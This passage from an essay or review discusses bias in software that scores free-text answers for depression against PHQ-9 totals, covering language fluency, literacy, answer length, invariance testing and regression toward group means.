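### Second languages, literacy and short answers

There is much less evidence about people who write in a second language. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) explains that a test in a language someone doesn't speak fluently partly measures their fluency. This probably affects free text more than the PHQ-9, because people have to find their own words for an open answer but only have to understand the words on a questionnaire. Someone who would write "hollow" or "worn down" in their first language might write only "bad" in their second. The study of age and word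 choice can't show how much this matters, because all its participants had English as their first language.

Literacy raises a similar problem. The studies in Peru and Madagascar found that the questionnaires worked the same way at different levels of education, but those findings don't apply to free-text answers. A person who finds writing difficult may write "tired, can't sleep" and stop. If the software treats unmentioned symptoms as absent, that person will get a lower score than an equally depressed person who writes a full page.

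Answer length varies widely even when people speak. In Perez-Toro and colleagues' study, English answers averaged 34 words with a standard deviation of 32. In interviews, language-model raters tended to flag people who talked more over people with the same PHQ-8 scores who talked less. A service could reduce the problem by letting people choose words from a list or answer aloud, and by asking a follow-up question when an answer is very short.

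### Why invariance is harder to test for text

Everyone who completes the PHQ-9 answers the same nine items, so researchers can compare groups item by item. Free text has no fixed items to compare, since one person may write about sleep and another about a divorce. A model that scores the text may also combine a thousand numbers that have no individual meaning.

Researchers can instead compare the final scores. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, describes two signs of bias: a model gives different scores to groups with the same true level, or it is more accurate for one group than another. *FairTree* describes a method that automatically searches for subgroups that show these signs. In practice, researchers usually use a questionnaire score in place of the true level, and Tay and colleagues warn that this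 score can also be biased.

Software trained on PHQ-9 totals can learn this bias along with the questionnaire's other systematic errors. If one group plays down its symptoms and scores 3 points too low, software that copies the error will look fair when judged against the PHQ-9, while software that measures depression correctly will appear to overrate the group by 3 points.

Unbiased questionnaire scores wouldn't remove every difficulty, because uncertain predictions fall closer to the average. Suppose the average PHQ-9 score is 6 in one age group and 10 in another, and software that can infer age from people's words explains half the variation within each group. Two people who both score 10 on the form will get different predictions on average:

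younger group: 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 10

older group: 6 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 8

The older person falls below the cut-off because older people in this example are usually less depressed. Each group's predictions are right on average, yet two people with the same score get different results. More accurate predictions would shrink this difference, but adjusting the group averages can't both keep each group's predictions right on average and give people with the same score the same result.

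### Letting people use their own words

Supporters of open answers could reply that fixed items cause much of the problem. The PHQ-9's items come from an American manual, and people who experience or describe distress differently have to fit it into its nine categories. In an invented example, a widower might write, "There's been a stone in my chest since the funeral," which no PHQ-9 item covers.

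Some evidence supports part of this argument. People of different ages describe their mental health in different words, and people with depression often mention mental pain, which the PHQ-9 leaves out. But these findings are about what people write, and do not show whether software scores it equally well across groups. Rai and colleagues' results suggest that it does not, at least for public posts. The DAIC-WOZ interviews gave a more favourable result, but it depends on nine depressed African American participants.

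Software may also ignore the widower's sentence, or classify it as a heart complaint, if its training data included few people like him. A clinician who reads the answer could ask him what he means.

A direct test would give the PHQ-9 and an open question to people from several groups, then have clinicians who know how each group talks about distress interview everyone. Researchers would need about 250 people with depression in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between 85% in one group and 75% in another.
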